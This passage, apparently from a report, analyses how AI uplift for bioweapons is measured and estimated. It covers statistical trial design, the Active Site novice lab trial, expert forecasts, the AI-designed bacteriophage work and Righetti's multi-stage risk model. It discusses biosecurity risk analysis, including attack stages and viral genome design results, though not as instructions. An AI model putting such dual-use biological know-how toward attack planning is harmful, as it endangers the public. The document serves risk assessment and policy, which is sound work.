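Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, the usual design for finding an effect. Researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference, and they report an effect only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

A study designed to exclude an effect would start from the opposite assumption, that the model helps by at least a stated margin. Researchers could report that the help is smaller only if the data contradicted this assumption. Medical researchers use a similar method to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. In either case, researchers have to choose the margin before the study begins and recruit enough people for the confidence interval to fall below it if the true effect is zero.

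Suppose that an assessor wants to rule out 5 extra successes per 100 novices. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group, where *p* is the success rate in both groups if the models have no effect and *d* is the margin:

- *p* = 0.066 and *d* = 0.05
- *n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 420

Using 1.645 allows a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that does reach the margin, and using 1.282 gives a 90% chance of clearing a model that has no effect. The study would need about 840 people, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. With a margin of 15 extra successes per 100, it would need only about 50 people per group by the same formula. Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding how much uplift would be too much, and OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody yet knew.

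Study design also affects a developer's incentive to recruit more participants. In a study that looks for an effect, a small sample makes a null result more likely, and the developer can report that as good news. If the study instead starts from the assumption that the model helps with misuse and tries to rule that out, a small sample makes the assumption harder to reject, so a developer who wants to show that the model doesn't help has a reason to recruit more people.

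Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as "material" only if access to the model improves attack plans by a statistically significant amount over public tools. Its large study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning by people with little training confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The framework fixes the participants, comparison and scoring in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But "no confirmed material uplift" in biology does not show that the model gives no uplift, and readers need the upper bound on the effect to know how much is still possible.

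### When the count is zero

A count of zero does not rule out a true rate above zero. By the "rule of three", if an event has not happened in *n* independent tries, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. An event with probability *p* on each try has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not happening in *n* tries. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so at any higher rate, at least one event would have happened more than 95% of the time.

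If none of the 77 people with LLMs in the Active Site trial had completed the core tasks, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 77, or 3.9%. At that rate, about 39 of 1,000 similar people who tried equally hard would succeed. Four of the 77 actually succeeded, which puts the same kind of limit at about 11.5%.

The rule also works for events over time. No AI-enabled biological attack has become publicly known in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 attacks a year.

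Four years without a known AI-enabled biological attack puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of such attacks, and cannot exclude the possibility that AI has doubled the historical rate of biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database that records 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or 0.72 a year, out of 209,706 attacks of all kinds. Most of the 36 were minor, and they killed an average of 0.25 people each. The true rate of AI-enabled attacks may well be zero.

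The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe when the models have changed so much. If only models from the past year could give real help, only that year counts, and the limit rises to 3 attacks a year. Preparation also takes time, so a plot begun with a 2026 model might not have come to light yet.

This limit also assumes that investigators detect every attack and recognise the part AI played. If they would notice only half of the attacks, the limit doubles to 1.5 a year. They may never see the attacker's conversations with a model, particularly if the attacker used a private computer to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Failed attempts are even easier to miss, since someone whose cultures die has little reason to tell anyone.

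Finally, the calculation counts a contaminated letter and a pandemic each as one attack. People worry most about very large attacks, which would be rare even if AI had made them much more likely. Four years without such an attack is weak evidence about a danger that might occur only once in fifty years.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* addresses the narrower question of whether an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. It finds no public evidence that one has, and sensibly argues that people should say so plainly without treating the matter as settled.

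### The argument from low scores

Developers used to have an easier way to argue that a model was safe. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, explains in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies could point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. If a model was worse than a virologist at solving laboratory problems, it presumably could not give a novice a virologist's abilities. A company could also repeat the test on each new model within days.

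This argument was never conclusive, because a model can know less than an expert and still know far more than a novice. It also relied on good elicitation, meaning that the testers had got the model to perform at its best. But it did give a rough upper limit on how much a model could help.

Developers could no longer cite scores below those of experts as a reason to believe their models were safe once the models outscored the experts. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, as the Active Site trial made clear. Still, several developers responded by adding safeguards and saying they could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices.

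### What a better trial would still leave open

Even a much larger trial with a low upper bound would measure only what its participants managed to get out of a model. In OpenAI's 2024 study, students spent a lot of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards, and nobody could use its web browsing or data analysis tools. In the Active Site trial, some people hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. Novices with LLMs scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, far below the newest models working alone. Part of that gap comes from comparing older models with newer ones, but some of it probably reflects how people used them. A determined attacker could practise for longer, or wait for someone to build better tools around the model.

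Each trial also tests only one kind of person doing one kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. If that is right, a trial could show no measurable effect among novices even if the model substantially helps biology graduates, who are also closer to being able to do harm.

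The upper bound of 2.6 from the Active Site trial applies to the models of mid-2025. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled the participants. Nobody has measured a new upper bound in the laboratory for the models people use now.

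Some developers save time by comparing their model with another AI model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial of whether novices got more help from Beam than from the Chinese model Kimi K3 in writing a plan to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This comparison makes sense for judging how much one more release would add to the danger. But if every developer used the latest rival as its baseline, each new model could show no significant uplift while the total help available kept growing.

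### Who has to prove what

If nobody can prove that a model is harmless, people have to decide what to do without that proof. Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who assert a danger, quoting Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They ask for a sound threat model, which is a detailed account of how a particular kind of AI would increase the risk, and a robust way of testing it.

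Peppin and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 fell short on both counts. In an early classroom study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully describing its methods. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies. Peppin and colleagues also knew of no study that tested whether better access to information makes the later stages of an attack more likely to succeed.

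This demand is practical because a vague threat model can lead a government to regulate the wrong thing. Peppin and colleagues criticise rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, because smaller models sometimes match larger ones and specialised biological tools need relatively little of it. They want researchers to study the whole chain from intention to the release of a biological agent, and to concentrate on the models with relevant abilities.

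In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera makes a sceptical case that doesn't depend on null results alone. An attack takes many steps, and seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give less than a 1% chance of overall success. If AI helps with only a few steps, the attempt is still very likely to fail. This is a good argument that the absolute risk is low, but a weaker argument that AI provides little uplift. If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 75%, the overall chance would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.6%.

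Peppin and colleagues also draw more from the early studies than those studies can support. They conclude that the LLMs of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. But RAND's study had twelve main teams, and OpenAI's experiment could detect only very large effects. The evidence justified saying only that nobody had demonstrated an increase. Peppin and colleagues do warn that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk, and they don't extend their conclusion to future models.

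The main reply is that waiting for proof carries a risk, which may be enormous if the potential harm is catastrophic. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely. At worst, only an attack would settle the question. Gupta and colleagues mention the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which governments must choose between acting early, with measures that may prove unnecessary, and waiting until it may be too late.

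The larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. On average, the safeguard is worth its cost if *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost, any probability above 0.1% is enough. No practical trial could show that the probability is lower than that. By the rule of three, even showing that fewer than 0.1% of novices can complete a laboratory task would take about 3,000 participants with no successes.

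People can use this arithmetic to justify almost anything if they are free to assert a large enough loss. Peppin and colleagues' demand for a threat model is a useful check. It seems fair to ask people who warn of a danger to explain in detail how it would come about and which safeguard would reduce it. Making them wait for a statistically significant result seems much less fair, because the studies that could produce one are few and small.

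### Righetti's lessons from the trial

One lesson Righetti's METR post draws from the Active Site trial is that careful trials take too long for commercial schedules, because a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing its release. Righetti proposes running larger trials about every six months to check how far developers can trust the quick benchmarks they use in between. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for demanding good evidence of safety before its release is stronger.

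Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But it took four people's full attention for more than a year, and Righetti thinks the field needs dedicated teams who can run such studies routinely.

Righetti also expects some of the most important trials to be much harder than this one. A trial might test, for example, whether AI helps a team of experts design something new. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

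The fourth lesson is that a trial is only one source of evidence, and nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Righetti recommends publishing the methods in full and recording predictions beforehand. This null result was informative largely because people had recorded their forecasts. Several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing it.

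Righetti urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for dangerous requests probably take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Righetti would also like researchers to shift time from proving that current models are safe to working out how to tell whether future models are dangerous.

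## Why is it hard to forecast what future models will do in biology?

Assessors want to know how much a future model will help a real person and whether it will do things no earlier model could, but benchmark scores, which are the easiest thing to predict, are a poor guide to both. Even the scores have surprised experts. In a 2025 study, most experts expected a virology milestone to arrive after 2030, but it arrived within months. Experts also disagree about what AI has already achieved, so forecasters don't always share a starting point.

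### Scores, useful help and new abilities

Benchmark scores are comparatively easy to forecast because testers can give every new model the same questions, and forecasters can extend the trend in the results. The trend isn't always smooth and has to flatten before it reaches 100%, but anyone who predicted in 2025 that scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) would keep rising was right.

A model's usefulness can grow much faster or much more slowly than its test scores. Small gains multiply across the steps of a project. If a better model raises a person's chance of success at each of ten independent steps from 80% to 95%, the chance of finishing rises from 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But if the model's advice is already sound and the person keeps failing because of poor manual technique, the model's scores could rise for years with little effect on the person's chance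 of finishing.

Forecasters also have very little data on how much models help people. Only one large trial has measured this in a laboratory, and a single result can't show a trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the models to help more in that trial than they did. Experts have therefore underestimated models' scores but overestimated how much models help, so a forecaster can't correct both errors by shifting every prediction in the same direction.

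Past results are a poor guide to a new ability because they contain no successes to extrapolate from. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, no AI model had written a complete working genome until September 2025, so a trend line drawn before then would have predicted continued failure. Even after the first success, it is hard to say how fast the ability will grow. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that nobody has a good sense of this. If a model shows early signs of being able to design viruses, the full ability might follow in six months, in a year or much later.

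### What experts predicted in 2025

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest study of expert opinion on this subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

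Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The wording does not limit this to attacks, or to cases that involve AI. They then gave new estimates for 13 imagined situations in which LLMs had reached a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert gave these answers:

| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
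| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year adds up to about 14%. The institute reported that the generalists' results were similar to the experts'.

Under the first part of the safeguards, governments would require the most advanced models to stay closed, meaning that developers don't release the model files, and developers would protect the models against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to check their customers and orders. Experts expected these measures together to remove most of the added risk, lowering the median forecast by 0.85 percentage points out of an increase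 of 0.95.

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the VCT to five teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team in April 2025. Most participants, who had answered only months earlier, were therefore wrong by at least five years. AI had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, by doing well on long written questions about biological threats.

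Part of this mistake was that participants seem to have greatly underestimated the models of the day. They had to guess how far away the milestone was without knowing how well a team would do. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared models with the teams only after the forecasts had shown how much the milestone mattered.

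The 1.5% figure is best read as what experts thought in early 2025 about a situation they considered remote. AI has met the condition attached to that figure, and the experts' answers give some reason to think the risk has risen, but it is not necessarily 1.5% now. A person who expects a milestone in the 2030s may picture it arriving alongside many other advances, such as models that can reliably guide a beginner through laboratory work. If the milestone comes early without the others, the same person might give a lower figure.

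### General models that use biological tools

The study was about LLMs, but LLMs and biological design tools are becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which is work usually done by specialised biology models. For each of the five targets OpenAI chose, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs appeared to bind in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of reporting by *Nature*.

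Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result is evidence of what the combination can do, not what GPT-6.2 could do alone. Binding to a target is also much simpler than the coordinated functions of a whole virus. But forecasters who project trends for LLMs and design tools separately can miss what the two achieve together. An LLM may suddenly gain an ability because someone else has released a tool it can run.

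Developers are also building biological tools from general models. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, which can run on a single workstation and predicts how a drug or other disturbance will change gene activity in a human cell. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #222* reports that DeepMind built it on Gemma 4, a general model, and trained it on data from more than 564 million cell states.

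Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design. If that happened, a forecast that assumed only experts could use design tools would be wrong, even if it correctly predicted how good the tools would become.

### Scarce data and slow experiments

Biologists who expect slower progress often cite limited data. Developers trained LLMs on an enormous supply of text people had already written, but much of the data a biological model needs comes from experiments. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo says that the data available to genome models is limited and will remain so, so he doubts that they will make a leap in reliability.

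Not Boring mentions a $1.8 billion effort by the research organisation CZI Biohub to collect data for models of the cell. But more data won't necessarily produce a better model. Early models of the cell performed worse than very simple methods, such as always predicting the average result. *LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for models trained on DNA, cites several studies that question how deeply such models capture the workings of DNA.

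Forecasters also don't know how much a model can do without data on a particular subject. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many forms of life, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes that the model then did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect people. That suggests the gap in the data works as a safeguard for now. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, of Johns Hopkins University, warn that further training could partly undo it. In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they say it is an open question how easy this would be. Berke raises the possibility that a later model might use more general data to work out what is missing, which would be harder to prevent.

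Laboratory work also slows progress, because someone has to make and test each promising design. CAS, a scientific information service, argues that this now limits the design of therapeutic viruses more than computing does. As genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and test rises much faster than the computing needed to generate them.

Automated laboratories could loosen this limit, but no benchmark trend shows when they might. LLMs that directed real equipment in 2026 did far worse than they had in simulation. Better robots, or models that recover from equipment faults, might loosen the limit quickly, because a low success rate matters less when testing is cheap. Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering at MIT, accepts that most ideas in biology fail. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, he worries about what happens when someone can make very many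 attempts.

Noahpinion also doubts that experts can judge how soon AI will reach their level. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI proved it weeks later. This example is a poor guide to how fast biology will advance, because a computer can check a proof, which lets a model easily try and fail many times, whereas a biological design has to work in living cells. But it does suggest that the parts of biology that people can do and check on a computer may advance faster than biologists expect.

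### Falling costs and open-weight models

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

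Cheaper computing gives more people access to existing abilities, so a forecaster has to predict when an ability will become affordable as well as when it will first appear. Lower prices also let people run a model many times and keep the best answer, so an old model can perform better than it did when it was first tested. But Epoch AI's figure covers only computing. Equipment, materials and trained staff don't become 13 times cheaper each year, so the total cost of a project that depends on them may barely fall.

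Open-weight models shorten the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, but the lag can differ by subject. In October, Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer than these estimates.

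In the most hopeful forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute study, experts expected the risk to fall back to 0.4% if governments required the most advanced models to stay closed. One assumption behind that forecast is weaker if an open-weight model can do the same things a few months later. The rule would then have to cover that model too, or most of the protection would have to come from checks on DNA orders. A developer that discovers a worrying ability in a closed model may also have only a few months to warn anyone.

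With biological design tools, there may be no lag between the leading models and open ones. Google DeepMind released CellGemma under a licence that lets anyone use it, and Evo 2 is open too. In these cases the leading model is already public, and nobody can recall it.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The best-known dispute about what AI can already do in biology concerns Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute posted a preprint called *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026 without the word "novel" in the title (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

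The researchers used the two models to write complete genomes based on ΦX174, a very small phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. It has 11 genes, and biologists have studied it for decades. The models produced around 700,000 candidates, according to Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time*. The team built 285 of them, and 16 worked, a success rate of 5.6%.

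None of the 16 phages can infect people. The team tested them on eight strains of *E. coli*. One phage affected only the intended strain, and the other 15 affected that strain and one other. The team's purpose was medical, since doctors may be able to use phages against bacteria that resist antibiotics. A mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, but a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

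Nothing in the experiment supports news reports that presented it as a step towards a weapon. The phages cannot infect human cells, and the models' training left out the viruses that can. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) said the work could be the first step towards a "nightmare scenario" of unstoppable pathogens. *AI can now create viruses from scratch*, an Earth.com article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, described the technology in its headline as "one step away from the perfect biological weapon".

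Other reports were more careful, though often under alarming headlines that left out the caveats. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature* said further down that the new viruses were quite similar to the original. Scripps News' *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* said that the phages cannot affect people and that it was unclear how well the method would work for other viruses.

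### How new were the viruses?

On 3 December 2026, eukaryote, a blogger with an academic background in phages, argued in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the researchers had exaggerated the novelty of the genomes. The team had given the models extra training on about 15,000 genomes from the same family as ΦX174 before generating new ones. The post compares this to training an LLM on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. If the result resembled Coleridge's poem, it would reflect the model's training on that poem and wouldn't show whether the model can write poetry.

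The similarity figures give this criticism some support. King and colleagues report that the 16 genomes were between 93.2% and 98.8% similar to their closest natural relatives. Designs closer to natural genomes were more likely to work, and 46% of those with at least 98% similarity succeeded. Seven of the 16 also picked up small changes that the models had not generated, some of which were essential for the phage to function.

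But the models did more than repeat a genome from their training data. Earlier research had found that about 20% of the mutations that alter a protein in ΦX174 are lethal. If each such mutation carries that risk independently, a genome with *n* of them survives with probability 0.8ⁿ:

- 25 mutations: 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4%
- 50 mutations: 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001%

Of the 42 designs with 25 to 50 of these mutations, 11 (26%) worked, so the models were choosing changes far better than chance would. Thirteen of the 16 genomes also contained mutations that the team could not trace to any known natural sequence. One phage had a packaging protein from a distant relative, although earlier researchers had found that ΦX174 itself did not survive the same swap.

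Chance is a weak baseline, however. A simpler program that recombined changes already found in related phages might beat it too. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, praised the laboratory work but wanted the researchers to test such simple alternatives alongside Evo. They wrote that it was hard to tell how much the AI had added without that comparison. This objection seems stronger than the comparison with Coleridge, because the phages can differ from natural ones and still not have required a large AI model.

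Two other specialists took nearly the opposite view from eukaryote and thought the same 16 phages were much more significant. Víctor de Lorenzo told Science Media Centre Spain that the work demonstrated a deep principle, that natural evolution has explored only a small part of what is possible. In the same collection of comments, the biochemist Juli Peretó said that earlier synthetic genomes had "plagiarised" natural ones, while the new method could explore a vast range of possibilities. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, took a middle position in Gulf News, saying that the phages were neither just sickly versions of existing viruses nor radically different from them.

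Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "new". None of the 16 genomes has been found in nature, but the same is true of almost any mutant. At least one is different enough to count as a new species under some definitions, which set the threshold at 95% similarity. None is a new type of virus. A reporter who writes "never seen in nature" and a critic who writes "98% the same" can therefore both be correct.

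The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the result depended on a tiny, thoroughly studied virus with thousands of known relatives, progress should be slower for viruses that are larger or less well known. If the models have captured something general about how genomes work, other viruses may follow sooner. Sixteen phages from one family are too few to show which explanation is right. Forecasters would learn more from an attempt on a different family of phages, with simpler methods tested alongside, than from another round with ΦX174.

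eukaryote thinks AI has not created novel viruses "yet, anyway", but still wants researchers to stop this line of work while they are ahead. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses himself, is more reassuring about the long term. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw (2026) summarises his argument that physics and biology limit what any designer can achieve, so a virus that is both extremely lethal and extremely contagious is unlikely. Wilke would rather see more effort go into preventing outbreaks of existing diseases such as measles.

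## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

Turning a test result into an estimate of risk requires figures for everything the test did not measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often a release would start an epidemic. Most of those figures are judgements, and they can change the estimate more than the test result does. Published estimates range from a fraction of 1% a year to more than 20% over five years, but much of that difference is because they describe different events.

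### The GovAI model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through such an estimate step by step for the research organisation GovAI. He considers one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, build a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose epidemics because they can kill far more people than most other biological attacks, and very small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances.

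The qualitative part of the report draws on published research and interviews with experts. Righetti identifies three barriers: finding a virus that would spread, doing the laboratory work, and planning and carrying out the operation without being stopped. He rates how hard each barrier is, how much experts agree, and how good the evidence is. His interviewees did not think any single barrier stops every attempt, or that removing one would make success certain.

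For each barrier, he then names a test result that would show AI had lowered it. For laboratory work, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who complete a full virology procedure within three months, by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial. For planning, expert judges would have to give AI-assisted plans an average of 7 out of 9 on the scale that Mouton and colleagues used at RAND, where teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5.

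The quantitative part multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates and everyone else. He has good data on the number of graduates and how deadly natural epidemics have been. For the other quantities, he relies on surveys, past cases and comparisons with better-documented events. The share of people who would try is especially uncertain. Past attempts to get biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, while a comparison with plots against American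 presidents suggests about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100, which Righetti thought unreasonable.

He also had to estimate how long people would keep trying. Of those willing to spend a month on such a project, he thinks about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. If so, AI would raise the overall success rate much only if it greatly sped up beginners' progress in their first few months. A trial of two or three months is therefore more informative than it might seem.

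Righetti puts the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI passed the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody added safeguards, his estimate would rise to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

Only part of that sevenfold rise comes from the trial result. Multiplying Righetti's central values, and changing them in two steps, gives these annual chances:

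- Current estimate: 0.16%
- Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11%, and nothing else changes: 0.47%
- All of Righetti's changes: 1.1%

The trial result by itself roughly triples the risk. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that AI would also double the success rate of people with doctorates, multiply that of people without science degrees by ten, and double the share of people outside the doctoral group who would try. These guesses are reasonable, but the trial would not have measured any of them. The planning test doesn't change any of the numbers, because Righetti assumes that better plans would roughly offset the lower ability of the people whom AI had newly helped through the laboratory work.

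### What the model leaves out

The model excludes states, larger groups, agents that don't spread from person to person, and accidents. Righetti therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. But he also leaves out any safeguards that developers or governments would add, so the figure for this one scenario could be too high. The headline estimates count only deaths, not illness or economic damage. Righetti withholds some of his reasoning about which viruses could cause an epidemic because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Withholding it is sensible, but outsiders can't fully check one of the six quantities as a result.

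Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the same scenario. Righetti says their results mostly matched his. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had already read his reasoning and numbers. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap with each other.

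The six experts and Righetti also differed on how much AI adds to the risk, which is the most important point here. The experts' median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 a year to 7,000, while Righetti's estimate rose sevenfold. This suggests that the experts agreed with him more about the rough size of the risk than about the effect of AI. But a median of six answers can easily shift, so the difference doesn't show that he is wrong.

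### A worked example

An invented example shows why such estimates vary so much. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an assessor thinks the chance of success at each is between 10% and 50%.

- Every stage at 10%: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%
- Every stage at 50%: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

The higher result is 3,125 times the lower one, although the assessor was unsure by only a factor of five at each stage.

This is the spread between the extremes, and the assessor would reach either end only by being wrong in the same direction at all five stages. If the five uncertainties are independent, an estimate that is too high at one stage will often offset one that is too low at another. On a logarithmic scale, the spread then grows with the square root of the number of stages. This makes it 5^√5, or about 37-fold, and narrows the plausible range to roughly 0.009% to 0.34%.

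But the assumption that errors are independent across stages is hard to defend. An assessor who underestimates beginners at one stage will probably do so at every stage, and one who trusts AI too much will repeat that mistake too. The realistic spread is therefore between 37-fold and 3,125-fold, and data on individual stages can't show where in that range it falls.

Any help from AI multiplies across stages in the same way. If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage, the overall chance doubles, but if it doubles the chance at each of the five stages, the overall chance is multiplied by 2⁵, or 32. A trial that covers only one stage can't show which of these is the case.

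Success at one stage can also be correlated with success at the next, because the same person has to get through all of them. Suppose 10 people in 100 are skilled and persistent and have an 80% chance of success at each stage, while the other 90 have a 10% chance. The average chance at a stage is 17%.

- Multiplying the averages: 0.17⁵ ≈ 0.014%
- Counting the two groups separately: 0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 3.3%

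The correct answer is about 230 times the naive one because almost everyone who reaches the later stages belongs to the skilled group, so 17% is far too low for those stages. Forecasters call this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Righetti warned his reviewers about it. He used his judgement to raise his estimates for the later stage, without adding a formal correlation to the model. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to separate. Another objected that someone good at the science may be terrible at staying hidden, which would make the correlation weak.

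Correlation also changes how much AI affects the overall success rate. If AI doubled the chance of success at every stage for the 90 less able people, each of them would be 32 times as likely to succeed. But the overall rate would rise only from 3.28% to 3.31%, because nearly all the successes come from the other ten. To raise it much, AI would have to help the weaker group far more, or help the people already close to succeeding.

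Ability and motive may also be linked, if Sandbrink is right that more people attempt a task that looks achievable. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If instead the share of graduates who would try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they exceed 100,000.

### What 77 forecasters expected

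The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory gave forecasters a rare chance to check their judgement. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These were the median answers:

| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
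| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they expected far more novices to succeed without AI. They thought LLMs would add 10 percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8. So their mistake was less about AI than about how hard their own work is for beginners, which had long been disputed. In his METR post, Righetti counts this new baseline for novices among the trial's most useful results.

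The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When the institute resampled the answers many times, the groups kept the same order in more than three quarters of the samples. That is some evidence that the superforecasters were better at this question, but with only one result, and a low one, anyone who tends to guess low would also score well.

The institute then asked about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI involvement. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the experts' figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. The middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% (about one such outbreak every 20,000 years) to 1% (one every century).

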